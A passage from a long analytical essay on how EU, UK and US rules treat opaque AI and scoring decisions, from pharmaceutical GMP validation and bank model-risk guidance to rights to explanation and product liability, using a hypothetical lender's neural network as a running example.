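Other requirements stop developers from fitting the network to the test. If the factory sets test data aside from a larger collection, the developers must never have had access to the test data. A small firm that can't keep its staff apart must pair anyone who might have seen the test data with a colleague who hasn't. The factory also has to record how many times it has used the data. This matters because a team that fails, retrains the network and tries again on the same 500 vials will eventually pass, even if the network hasn't improved on other vials.

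Once the network is in use, the factory has to watch for changes in its performance and in the vials. If a new supplier's glass is slightly greener, somebody must decide whether to repeat the tests, and must justify not repeating them.

### Is repeatability enough?

A frozen, repeatable network could pass all these tests and still not satisfy the draft. During testing, the system must also record which features of the test data contributed to each decision, where applicable using SHAP, LIME or a heat map that marks the most influential parts of a photograph. Someone must then review these features before the factory approves the results. The stated purpose is to ensure that the model is "making decisions based on relevant and appropriate features".

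Suppose staff photographed nearly all the cracked vials on a grey tray and the sound ones on the production line, both for training and for the test. The network might learn to recognise the tray. It would then do very well in the test, even on vials it had never seen, but miss cracked vials on the line. A heat map that lit up around the tray would reveal this fault, which further testing with photographs on the same two backgrounds would miss.

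This is a fairly modest kind of explanation, though. It applies only to the test, so nobody has to explain why the network rejected a particular vial in production. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the network's result, but not how they did so. Oddly, the draft also requires a deterministic model but recommends LIME, whose figures can change from one run to the next. It doesn't require the explanation to be repeatable.

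The draft also says that the system must, where applicable, log a confidence score for each prediction during testing, and that the factory should consider having the model label very uncertain cases "undecided". An inspector could then examine those vials. Pryce could treat scores close to 0.50 the same way.

### When a person makes up for less testing

The draft annex treats a human reviewer as another part of the process that might fail. If a manufacturer tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, the manufacturer must describe that person's responsibility in advance, monitor their training and the consistency of their work, and keep records. Depending on the risk, the reviewer may have to check every output.

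In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari calls this a trade. He thinks the human side is harder because companies have more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently. He describes a client whose AI tool read reports of problems in its factories and proposed a risk level for each. The quality team approved every proposal, and each one looked reasonable.

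Months later, the company compared the results by site and noticed that the tool had never rated an incident at one site as high-risk. That site did packaging, but the developers had trained the tool on data from a site that made sterile products. The tool looked for words from its training data, such as "sterile". When it didn't find them, it rated the incident low or at most medium, and some of those incidents should have been rated high.

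The reviewers couldn't see this by reading one report at a time. Test data from the packaging site would probably have exposed the error. So would a review of the features, if it had shown how much the tool relied on the word "sterile". The company did neither for that site before using the tool there. It now requires a formal assessment before using the tool at any site it wasn't trained on.

### Will the ban on generative models last?

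The consultation drew about 1,300 comments. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* reports that the responses suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI, so EMA held a workshop in Amsterdam and online. Experts presented evidence in an open session on 30 June 2026, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on 1 July.

EMA asked the experts how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models and how anyone would validate them. It asked how reliably "guardrails", meaning safeguards around a model, can prevent or contain invented data and wrong recommendations, and what evidence would prove it. It also asked how much human oversight a factory still needs once it has guardrails, whether that is enough for accuracy and accountability, and whether there are critical decisions for which "no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient". The drafters evidently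 hadn't settled whether the ban should become a set of conditions.

The evidence the regulators heard may have favoured allowing the technology. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists six topics, and every presenter represents an industry or professional association, such as EFPIA, the European trade body for drug companies. The presenters know how factories work, but many of their associations' members would like to use the technology.

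EMA expected the workshop to produce a report. The ban was still in the draft in early November. The agency had hoped to finish the annex by the end of 2026, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting two weeks before the workshop, gave early 2027 as the publication date.

Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, thinks the ban may be dropped but that this doesn't matter, because the rest of the draft conflicts with how language models work. Nobody outside the developer knows what text a model has learned from, so a factory can't prove that its test data are new to the model. The reasons a model gives for its answer are constructed after the fact, and its probabilities don't measure whether a statement is true.

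The last two problems are serious, and making the model repeatable solves neither, since it would give the same unreliable reasons and misleading probabilities each time. The problem with test data looks easier to solve. The draft allows a factory to collect its test data after training has finished, so a factory could download a fixed version of a model in March and test it on incident reports written in April, which the model can't have seen.

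### A factory that relied on an AI agent

*Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warning letter, dated 2 April, to a small Michigan company that used AI for its manufacturing documents. The company made homeopathic products, including some sold for shingles and genital herpes. Inspectors had found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes.

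The company told the inspectors that, to comply with FDA rules, it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records. It had not carried out process validation, which establishes that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. When the inspectors pointed this out, the company replied that it hadn't known of the requirement because the AI agent never mentioned it.

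The FDA cited the failure to review the AI's documents as itself a violation. If the company resumes production and uses AI for this work, any output must be "reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of its quality unit, the department that can approve or reject drugs and procedures. The owner remains responsible for the quality of the drugs.

Repeatability would not have helped, because a repeatable agent would have left out process validation every time. An explanation of how the agent composed its documents wouldn't have helped much either. The company needed someone who knew the rules independently of the agent and could notice what was missing. A signature from someone whose only knowledge of the rules came from the agent would satisfy the letter's wording but not its purpose. But the case is extreme, and it offers little guidance for a competent manufacturer whose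 quality staff read an AI's drafts carefully and still miss an error.

### What replaced SR 11-7

Bank supervisors in the United States have worried about faulty models for much longer. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. They told banks to examine the theory behind a model, keep monitoring it, compare its predictions with what happened, and have people independent of the developers challenge the results. A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted the guidance in 2017.

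On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also lists as withdrawn the agency's 1997 guidance to examiners on credit scoring models, the document closest to Pryce's work.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* describes the change as a shift from the risk of using bad models to the risk of not using models. The guidance gives some support to this reading, since its introduction calls continued use of models essential to banks' competitiveness. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

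The passage most relevant to unexplained systems concerns "conceptual soundness", or whether a model's design makes sense. The agencies accept that reviewing a model's theory may be important for some models, but that for others "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A bank could read the "or" as permission to check an inscrutable network by comparing it with another model, without explaining either. It would still have to examine and document its choices of data, assumptions and design, but this doesn't require anyone to know why the model gave a particular score.

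Suppose Pryce ran consumer lending at a large American bank and used a readable additive model as the benchmark. Of 2,000 past borrowers who repaid, her network would have refused 100 and the readable model 104, so the network does slightly better. If only 70 people appear on both lists, the network alone would have refused 30 good borrowers and the readable model alone 34. The comparison supports her choice of the network, but she can't use it to determine which model is right when they disagree about a new applicant. Her staff could still use such disagreements to decide which applications to look at again.

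The second main check is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. For a lender, this comparison misses most wrongful refusals. The guidance does little to correct this, because it defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". A bank loses a small profit when it turns away a good borrower, so by this measure the refusal may hardly count, even if the applicant loses a home because of it. Unlawful refusals count for more because they can lead to penalties.

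### Named people and an unenforceable standard

SR 26-2 also describes it as good practice to identify the individuals responsible for the main activities in a model's life, from development through validation to monitoring. Those who challenge a model should have the expertise to criticise it, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. This is close to Thompson's description of an overseer, and someone with all three is unlikely to become a crumple zone, blamed for a system they had little control over. But nobody has to sign for the model as a whole, the way a Qualified Person has to certify each batch.

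A bank can also disregard all of this without immediate consequences, because the guidance sets no enforceable standards and the agencies promise that failure to comply "will not result in supervisory criticism". They add in a footnote that supervisors may still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. A bank with no test results would be taking a considerable risk, even though no rule requires it to have any. Examiners had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters.

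### Generative AI in banks

The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2 because they consider these models "novel and rapidly evolving". In a European medicine factory, being outside the annex means that a language model may not be used for critical work. An American bank may use one to assess loans, but must decide for itself which controls are appropriate. Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of the concerns on their own. This is odd because the guidance covers a frozen scoring network but not a chatbot, which is harder to test since it may give two different answers to the same application.

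In April the agencies also said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular. They do not appear to have issued it by early December.

In November, the OCC filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The agency now calls AI "super intelligence", after an executive order that introduced the term. OCC (2026) advises judging a system more by the possible consequences of failure than by its sophistication. For example, a simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

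Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework, under which banks may identify accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI. They may also have a person either approve outputs before use or monitor the system with a practical ability to step in. If a model's outputs aren't repeatable, that is one reason to adapt how often and how independently the bank tests it. Explainability is one of several factors in rating the risk. Neither repeatability nor explainability is a condition of use, and the framework, like SR 26-2, creates no enforceable requirements.

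The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI. According to a footnote, the content was "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human", who is not named. The FDA's letter to the Michigan company set a stricter standard by requiring the reviewer to be an authorised member of a particular department.

### Would Pryce's network pass?

The European draft is about medicines and the American guidance doesn't cover British lenders, but applying both to Pryce's network shows how much they differ.

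Under rules like the draft annex, repeatability would make her network eligible for consideration and her test results more useful. The refused applicants missing from her test data would still be a problem, and the experimental loans only partly fill that gap. She would also have to show that the network does at least as well as whatever it replaced, and the lender may not know how many good applicants its underwriters used to refuse. Even if she resolved these problems, someone would have to review which entries on the form drove the decisions, and an expert would have to object if the network relied heavily on postcodes.

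SR 26-2 would be easier to satisfy. Pryce would need a sensible account of how the developers built the network, a comparison with another model or some measure of interpretability, results from real loans, and named people to keep checking the network. Repeatability would not formally count towards meeting the guidance. It would make the comparison easier to reproduce, but it would not excuse an error that the network made consistently.

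A lender would find it hard to copy the medicine inspectors' approach in full. A Qualified Person can send sample vials to a laboratory to learn whether they are cracked, independently of the network's output. If the network rejects a good vial, the factory loses the price of it, and nobody is entitled to an explanation. Pryce has no comparable test for the applicant who scored 0.47. Even if Pryce passed every check in SR 26-2, a different law would still entitle an American applicant to the reasons for the refusal.

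## When is the affected person legally owed reasons?

Laws of this kind rest on the moral claim that anyone who makes a decision about another person's vital interests owes that person reasons. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure applied this claim to AI in 2021. In *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Da Silva calls Maclure's version of the argument the most complete, but rejects it.

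Maclure starts from public reason, an idea that John Rawls made central to political philosophy. People in a free society disagree about religion, morality and much else. As *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* explains, if a rule rests only on beliefs that some people reasonably reject, those people are subject to the will of others. Whoever imposes a rule must therefore justify it on grounds that all reasonable people can share.

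Maclure extends this to any organisation whose decisions affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. Nobody can judge whether an organisation's reasons are acceptable without knowing them, and AI researchers can't translate a piece of a network's code into reasons in ordinary language. So he wants the law to require organisations to show that they can explain and justify their algorithmic decisions.

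Maclure answers the objection that human minds are opaque too by arguing that we shouldn't compare one brain with one network, because people who make important decisions work inside institutions. A judge may not know her own motives, but she has to hear both sides, and a higher court can overturn her decision.

Da Silva uses the same point about institutions to defend opaque AI. Before a doctor can use a new medical tool, it usually has to pass clinical trials and a regulator's review, and in some countries an assessment of whether the public should pay for it. Professional guidelines and the law of negligence then limit how the doctor uses it. These steps supply reasons for using the tool and chances to object to it. None of them requires anyone to know how the tool works, and doctors have long prescribed lithium, for example, without knowing how it works.

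Da Silva then presents Maclure with a dilemma. If public reason requires people to know how a tool reaches its results, it requires more than medicine has ever provided. If it requires only good reasons for allowing the tool, there can be such reasons for an opaque one. Da Silva imagines an opaque tool that has worked well for years in many different groups of patients. A SHAP analysis then gives an odd account of which inputs matter. He would investigate but leave the tool in use.

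The argument is persuasive about medicine, and Da Silva limits it to that field and to "at least lower risk" tools. But it depends on outsiders checking the tool, and only people who work for the lender have tested Joan Pryce's network. An independent audit could fix that. A harder problem is that Da Silva gives reasons for allowing a tool, while the refused applicant wants reasons for the refusal.

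Rawls offers a possible way to connect the two. In imperfect procedural justice, as Buijsman describes Rawls's account, a criminal trial is a just procedure if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. A particular verdict is then justified because it came from that procedure, consistently applied. Pryce could say the same of the 0.47, since a repeatable network is consistent. But a defendant also hears the charge and the evidence and can answer them. Da Silva relies on a standard for rationing medical care that includes a chance to appeal, and it is hard to appeal without knowing what to dispute. Maclure seems to be right about this much, and most laws on automated decisions are consistent with his view, although many require less explanation than he wants.

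### Meaningful information about the logic

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can insist that a human intervene, give their side and contest the result.

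Article 15 lets people find out what an organisation is doing with their data. If the organisation makes automated decisions of this sort, it must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR* (Douglas, 2025) notes that lawyers still argue about this phrase. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have settled part of the argument.

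The SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, was about who makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a poor score for someone who was then refused a loan. The agency would not reveal how it weighted the data, and argued that it only provided information while the lender decided. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could be left without an explanation, because the agency would not owe them one and the lender would not have one to give.

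Pryce's lender built its own network, so it couldn't blame a supplier. SCHUFA matters more for the remedy of adding a human underwriter. The refusal still falls under Article 22 if the underwriter sees the score, here 0.47, and nearly always follows it, but probably doesn't if the underwriter never sees the score. Then the applicant would be more likely to get real reasons, because a person had thought about the case, but would lose the right to demand them under Article 15.

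### The €10 phone contract

In February 2025, the court considered what an explanation must contain, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information, and a second court, in Vienna, had to decide what it must disclose. The Vienna court thought this should include the mathematical formula, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*.

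The Court of Justice instead said that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's summary of the ruling, says that merely communicating an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible enough explanation. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* says the same of a detailed description of every step in the calculation. Pryce therefore couldn't comply by sending the applicant a file of parameters or a printout of every multiplication that led to 0.47.

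The court also suggested that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Pryce can do this, since the lender already has several such counterfactuals. The lender could write that it used the applicant's income, debts, payment record and time in the same job, and that its network estimated the chance of repayment from these. It could add that it refuses anyone below 0.50 and that an income of £30,640 would have been enough.

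Whether this letter would satisfy the court depends on what the court meant by "principles". It could have meant patterns connecting people's data to their results, some of which the staff can find by running the network on altered forms, or the network's internal workings, which nobody can describe. The first seems more likely, since it would be strange to recommend counterfactuals and then reject them for not revealing the mechanism. But the court said only that such information could be appropriate, so a judge could still want more. The word "actually" also rules out giving a plausible reason that made no difference to the score.

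A replay doesn't show the logic behind a decision, but it could help in a dispute like CK's, where a customer with a good score wants to know why the company found her credit standing insufficient. A court could have someone run the stored version of the system on her stored data and check whether it gives the result the phone company received.

The lender may object that even a few counterfactuals reveal trade secrets, since a competitor who collected enough of them could copy the network. The lender must then show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the lender's interest in secrecy against the applicant's right to know. Austria's data protection law had a provision that put trade secrets first as a general rule, but the EU Court of Justice held that the GDPR doesn't allow national law to do this.

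### Decisions that a person helped to make

The GDPR right does not cover decisions in which a human played a real part. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many of these. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring, and the decision has a significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, so someone refused a loan by a fully automated process would probably rely mainly on the GDPR.

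Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026. But it applies only if a system counts as high-risk, so applicants probably can't rely on it until the postponed rules for credit scoring take effect in December 2027.

Suppose an underwriter at an EU lender sees the network's estimate of 0.47 for the applicant, reads the file and refuses the application. The lender can easily explain the system's role: it supplied an estimate, which the underwriter weighed with the rest of the file. The "main elements of the decision" are harder to identify. They might be the underwriter's own grounds, but if the underwriter relied heavily on the 0.47, they might also include whatever produced it. In that case counterfactual tests would help, while a replay would show only that the underwriter had seen the right number.

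Douglas thinks no after-the-fact explanation of an opaque model is reliable enough to satisfy these rights, because tools such as LIME only approximate the model. He would limit fully automated decisions to readable models. He also argues that nobody should automate predictions about things people can influence by their own choices, such as whether an applicant will default on a car loan.

Douglas's criticism of approximations doesn't apply to counterfactuals that come from running the network itself. His wider objection would rule out both ordinary credit scoring and Pryce's network, even if people could understand how the network works. Lenders have to estimate whether someone will repay, and an underwriter who does this is also predicting that person's future choices.

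### Britain's new safeguards

Pryce works in Britain, where the GDPR remained in force as domestic law after Brexit. Parliament has since replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, whose safeguards took effect in February 2026. The old article banned significant automated decisions unless an exception applied. The new ones generally allow them if the organisation provides safeguards, but keep tighter limits on decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

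Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. An organisation judging this must consider how far it reached the decision by profiling, which means using personal data to predict things about someone. The safeguards in Article 22C require the lender to give the applicant information about the decision and enable them to make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers make further rules on the definition and the safeguards, including what counts as meaningful involvement.

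Article 22C doesn't explicitly require the information to include reasons. But the British version of Article 15 entitles the applicant to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling came after Brexit, so British courts don't have to follow it, though they may take it into account. A letter with accurate counterfactuals would be Pryce's best attempt at complying.

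Replaying the decision would not serve as human intervention. Because the network is repeatable, an employee who responds to a complaint by running the application again will get 0.47 and can truthfully report that the lender has "reconsidered" the case and reached the same result. The applicant needs someone who can look at other evidence and approve the loan.

### The principal reasons for refusing credit

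Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have required American lenders that turn down an applicant to state the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender can't just write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. Pryce's most natural answer, that 0.47 is below 0.50, would therefore be unlawful in the United States.

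The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the rule, says in its official commentary that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". It adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If the applicant's debts lowered the score, for example, the lender can give the debts as a reason without explaining why the network treats debts as it does.

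A lender can therefore meet the duty while using an opaque network, provided it can find out which factors mattered. If it can't, it can't lawfully use the network to turn people down, however accurate the network is.

CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders had to give specific reasons even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify any. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders not to tick the nearest item on the bureau's sample form if it wasn't the true reason. If an algorithm marked someone down for their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

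The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its notice (Federal Register, 2025), it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said it would not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them. It also planned to do less enforcement in general. The circulars were still withdrawn in early December 2026.

The law did not change when the bureau withdrew its account of it. The Act still requires specific reasons, the commentary still requires accurate ones, and neither has an exception for complicated algorithms. Other federal agencies enforce the Act too, and applicants can sue. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the bureau has since narrowed or removed three other protections in Regulation B, and that two organisations sued over this in October. Those changes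 concern discrimination, not the duty to give reasons.

### Finding the principal reasons

To find the principal reasons for a score that nobody can explain, a lender might use the method that the commentary describes for traditional scorecards, which award separate points for each entry on the form. The lender compares the applicant's points for each entry with the average among people who only just passed, and reports the entries with the biggest shortfalls. The lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

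A neural network does not give each entry separate points, but the staff can approximate the method with counterfactual tests. Suppose Pryce's lender were American, and people who only just pass typically earn £31,000, owe £6,000, have missed no payments and have spent six years in the same job. The staff replace the applicant's entries with these, one at a time.

| Entry | Applicant | Typical narrow pass | Score after the swap | Gain |
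|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | One | None | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Income | £28,000 | £31,000 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Debts | £9,000 | £6,000 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Time in job | Six years | Six years | 0.47 | 0 |

The American notice is about what counted most against the applicant, so the lender would report the missed payment first, then the income, then the debts. A European letter built around the smallest change that would have reversed the refusal would start with income instead, and both letters would be true.

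The staff would have to test every entry, because a lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one that makes no obvious sense. If a network lowered someone's score because their salary arrived on the 27th of the month, the notice would have to mention the date. Testing one entry at a time can also miss that two factors matter only in combination. If a missed payment lowers the score only for people with debts above £8,000, removing either the missed payment or the debt raises the score by the same amount, so one problem appears twice on the list. It appears to be unsettled whether a court would accept such tests for a neural network. They would be much less practical for a system that read thousands of bank transactions.

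Repeatability matters here because the stated reasons apply to only one version of the network. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep the application, the information used to judge it and the stated reasons for 25 months. If the lender deletes the old network before somebody questions the reasons, it can no longer show that they were accurate. Replaying the decision would show that the staff had tested the version that refused the loan, but would not itself satisfy the notice rule.

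Applicants have further rights if the refusal relied on a report from a credit agency. The lender must then disclose any credit score it used and the key factors that lowered it, normally no more than four. This can create arbitrary differences between applicants. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that when a lender turns someone down after checking their rent history, that person's rights depend on how the lender got the record. It also reports a warning from the Federal Reserve in November that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices. A notice that names such a record may be the first sign an applicant gets that the lending was unfair.

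### Colorado and California

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The governor signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the replacement drops the requirements to manage risks and assess impacts, and focuses on telling people about decisions. The law firm warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the new law. The state is still preparing for it. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), Colorado's Department of Law has adopted rules that count managing existing loans and collecting debts as financial services.

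Colorado's amended AI law applies when an automated system materially influences an important decision about someone, such as one about a job, insurance or a loan. If the decision goes against them, the organisation has 30 days to explain it and the system's role in it. The person can ask for more information about the system and the data, correct factual errors, and obtain a meaningful human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), this means banks must show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse them. Lenders that already send notices under federal credit law may be able to adapt those instead of sending a second notice.

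Colorado's requirements for the reviewer are unusually specific. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, consider the relevant evidence and not simply defer to the system. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the "principal factors used to generate the output". Pryce's tests could identify those factors, as they could for a federal notice. The lender wouldn't have to reveal the network's parameters.

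Repeatability helps an applicant most directly when they use their right to correct data. If the lender mistyped the applicant's debts, it can correct the entry, run the same version of the network again and see whether the error caused the refusal. Without a repeatable system, the lender couldn't be sure whether a better score came from the correction or from chance. The law doesn't require the lender to correct the score, so the applicant would have to ask for a human review to get the decision changed.

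Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must usually give the organisation 60 days to fix a violation before acting, if it can be fixed. An applicant who got a useless letter could report the lender but not sue it under this law. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* also criticises the law for exempting many of the industries most likely to use these systems.

The California privacy agency's regulations on automated decisions came into force in January 2026, but organisations that already use such systems for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations apply where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. People can ask for enough information about the system's logic to understand how it processed their data to produce its output, and can ask how the organisation used that output. They can often opt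 out of the automated decision, but an organisation doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision.

The access right resembles the one in the GDPR, and counterfactuals would probably meet most of it, though a replay alone would not. Few refused borrowers may benefit, however. The regulations list lending as a significant decision, but the state's privacy law exempts personal information already covered by federal financial privacy law, including much of what a lender collects from applicants.

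### Teachers who couldn't check their scores

Besides the legislation already described, the Constitution's guarantee of due process may apply when an American public body makes the decision. It forbids a state from taking away someone's liberty or property without a fair procedure, and a job protected by a contract can count as property.

The Houston school district rated teachers partly by a score that a private company, SAS, calculated from their pupils' test results. The score was meant to measure each teacher's effect on pupils' progress by comparing that progress with progress elsewhere in Texas. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS treated its software as a trade secret, and the district didn't check the results. The teachers' union sued, and its expert testified that outsiders could not reproduce the scores with the information available to them.

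In May 2017 a federal court refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that this procedure was unfair, because they couldn't check their scores. The scores might be wrong because of a typing mistake or a fault in the code, and without the company's equations and data they would remain "a mysterious 'black box,' impervious to challenge". Even when the district found a mistake, it couldn't promptly correct it, because changing one score could alter all the others. The court rejected the teachers' separate claim that the scores were so inaccurate that using them was irrational.

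The case settled that October, before a final ruling. The district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores could not be verified.

The problem was that the teachers couldn't repeat SAS's calculations, though SAS presumably could. Letting an expert working for the teachers rerun them would have met a large part of the objection, because the expert could have found a typing mistake or an error in the code. A rerun wouldn't have told a teacher why the score was low, but the court was mainly concerned with whether the teachers had a real chance to find and correct errors.

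### A sentence and a secret score

The Wisconsin Supreme Court had been less demanding in 2016, in *State v. Loomis*, although the person affected had much more at stake. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS, the commercial program for predicting reoffending, rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned this when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the rating's accuracy because the company kept its method secret.

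The court ruled against him for two main reasons. COMPAS had used public records and his own answers to a questionnaire, so he could check that the information was correct. The judge had also relied on other grounds and said that he would have given the same sentence without the rating. But the court ruled that judges may not use COMPAS to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, and that reports with its ratings must carry several warnings, one of which is that the company won't disclose how it weighs the factors.

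Differences between the cases partly explain the results. Houston's teachers couldn't check the inputs or the calculation, and they could lose their jobs over a score. Loomis could check the inputs, and his rating was, at least officially, one consideration among several. But the reasoning in *Loomis* is weak on both points. Knowing that the form correctly recorded a missed payment, for example, doesn't help anyone judge whether the system gave it too much weight. And the court had to take the judge's word for how little the rating had influenced him, although people are often mistaken about their own reasons.

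Counterfactual tests would have helped Loomis considerably. If his lawyers had changed an answer irrelevant to his conduct and the rating had dropped sharply, they could have raised a specific objection with the judge without learning the company's formula.

Neither case would help the applicant who scored 0.47, because due process binds public bodies and Pryce's lender is private. Even a city that made loans would probably owe a new applicant little, since due process mainly protects things people already have, such as the teachers' jobs. But if the city used a similar network to cut off someone's existing benefits, the reasoning in the Houston case would require it to give that person a realistic way to verify the score. A replay that only city staff could run would not provide one.

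## Who is liable when an unexplained decision causes harm?

Someone harmed by a decision may want compensation even if they can't get useful reasons for it. Liability law determines who has to pay, and an unexplained decision can make a claim easy or nearly hopeless to win, depending on what the person suing has to prove.

The difference is clearest with physical injuries. In a hypothetical case, a frozen neural network controls a woman's insulin pump. Before lunch she enters the grams of carbohydrate she is about to eat, and the network sets the dose. One day it gives her 9 units when she needed 3. She faints, falls and breaks her wrist.

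Under fault-based liability, she must prove that the maker was careless and that the carelessness caused her fall. She might suspect that the developers trained the network on too few people like her. But to prove that this mistake led to the 9 units, she would have to trace its effect through the network, which nobody can do. The maker can also win by showing that it took reasonable care, so good validation results may defeat her claim even though the pump injured her.

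Under strict liability, the patient must prove that the pump was defective, that she was hurt, and that the defect caused the injury. It doesn't matter how careful the maker was. An opaque network can still make the defect hard to prove, because the dose might have been a correct response to what she typed. But she no longer has to find anyone's mistake or trace it through the network.

### Software as a product

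The EU has had strict liability for products since 1985, but its old directive was written with physical goods in mind, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), number 2024/2853, explicitly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, as does a company that puts its own name on somebody else's system or builds one for its own use. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

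A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Warnings can't make an unsafe product safe, so a note in the leaflet that the pump may occasionally behave unpredictably wouldn't protect its maker.

The directive also covers machines that keep learning, like the lift that stranded Matthias's executive. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. Manufacturers can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they sold the product, but not if it came from software or updates still under their control. Matthias might point out that this makes the manufacturer pay without showing that it deserves blame, which is the purpose of strict liability.

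### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant normally has to prove the defect and the causal link. The directive makes this easier in two ways that matter for systems nobody can explain.

First, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, such as by limiting who sees a document. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understood form, and the defendant may have to compile new documents from its records. Handing over files of the pump's parameters would therefore probably not be enough.

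Second, the court must presume that the product was defective, without proof from the claimant, if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The safety-rule presumption covers a product that lacks a legally required means of recording its operation. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if defects of that kind typically cause such damage.

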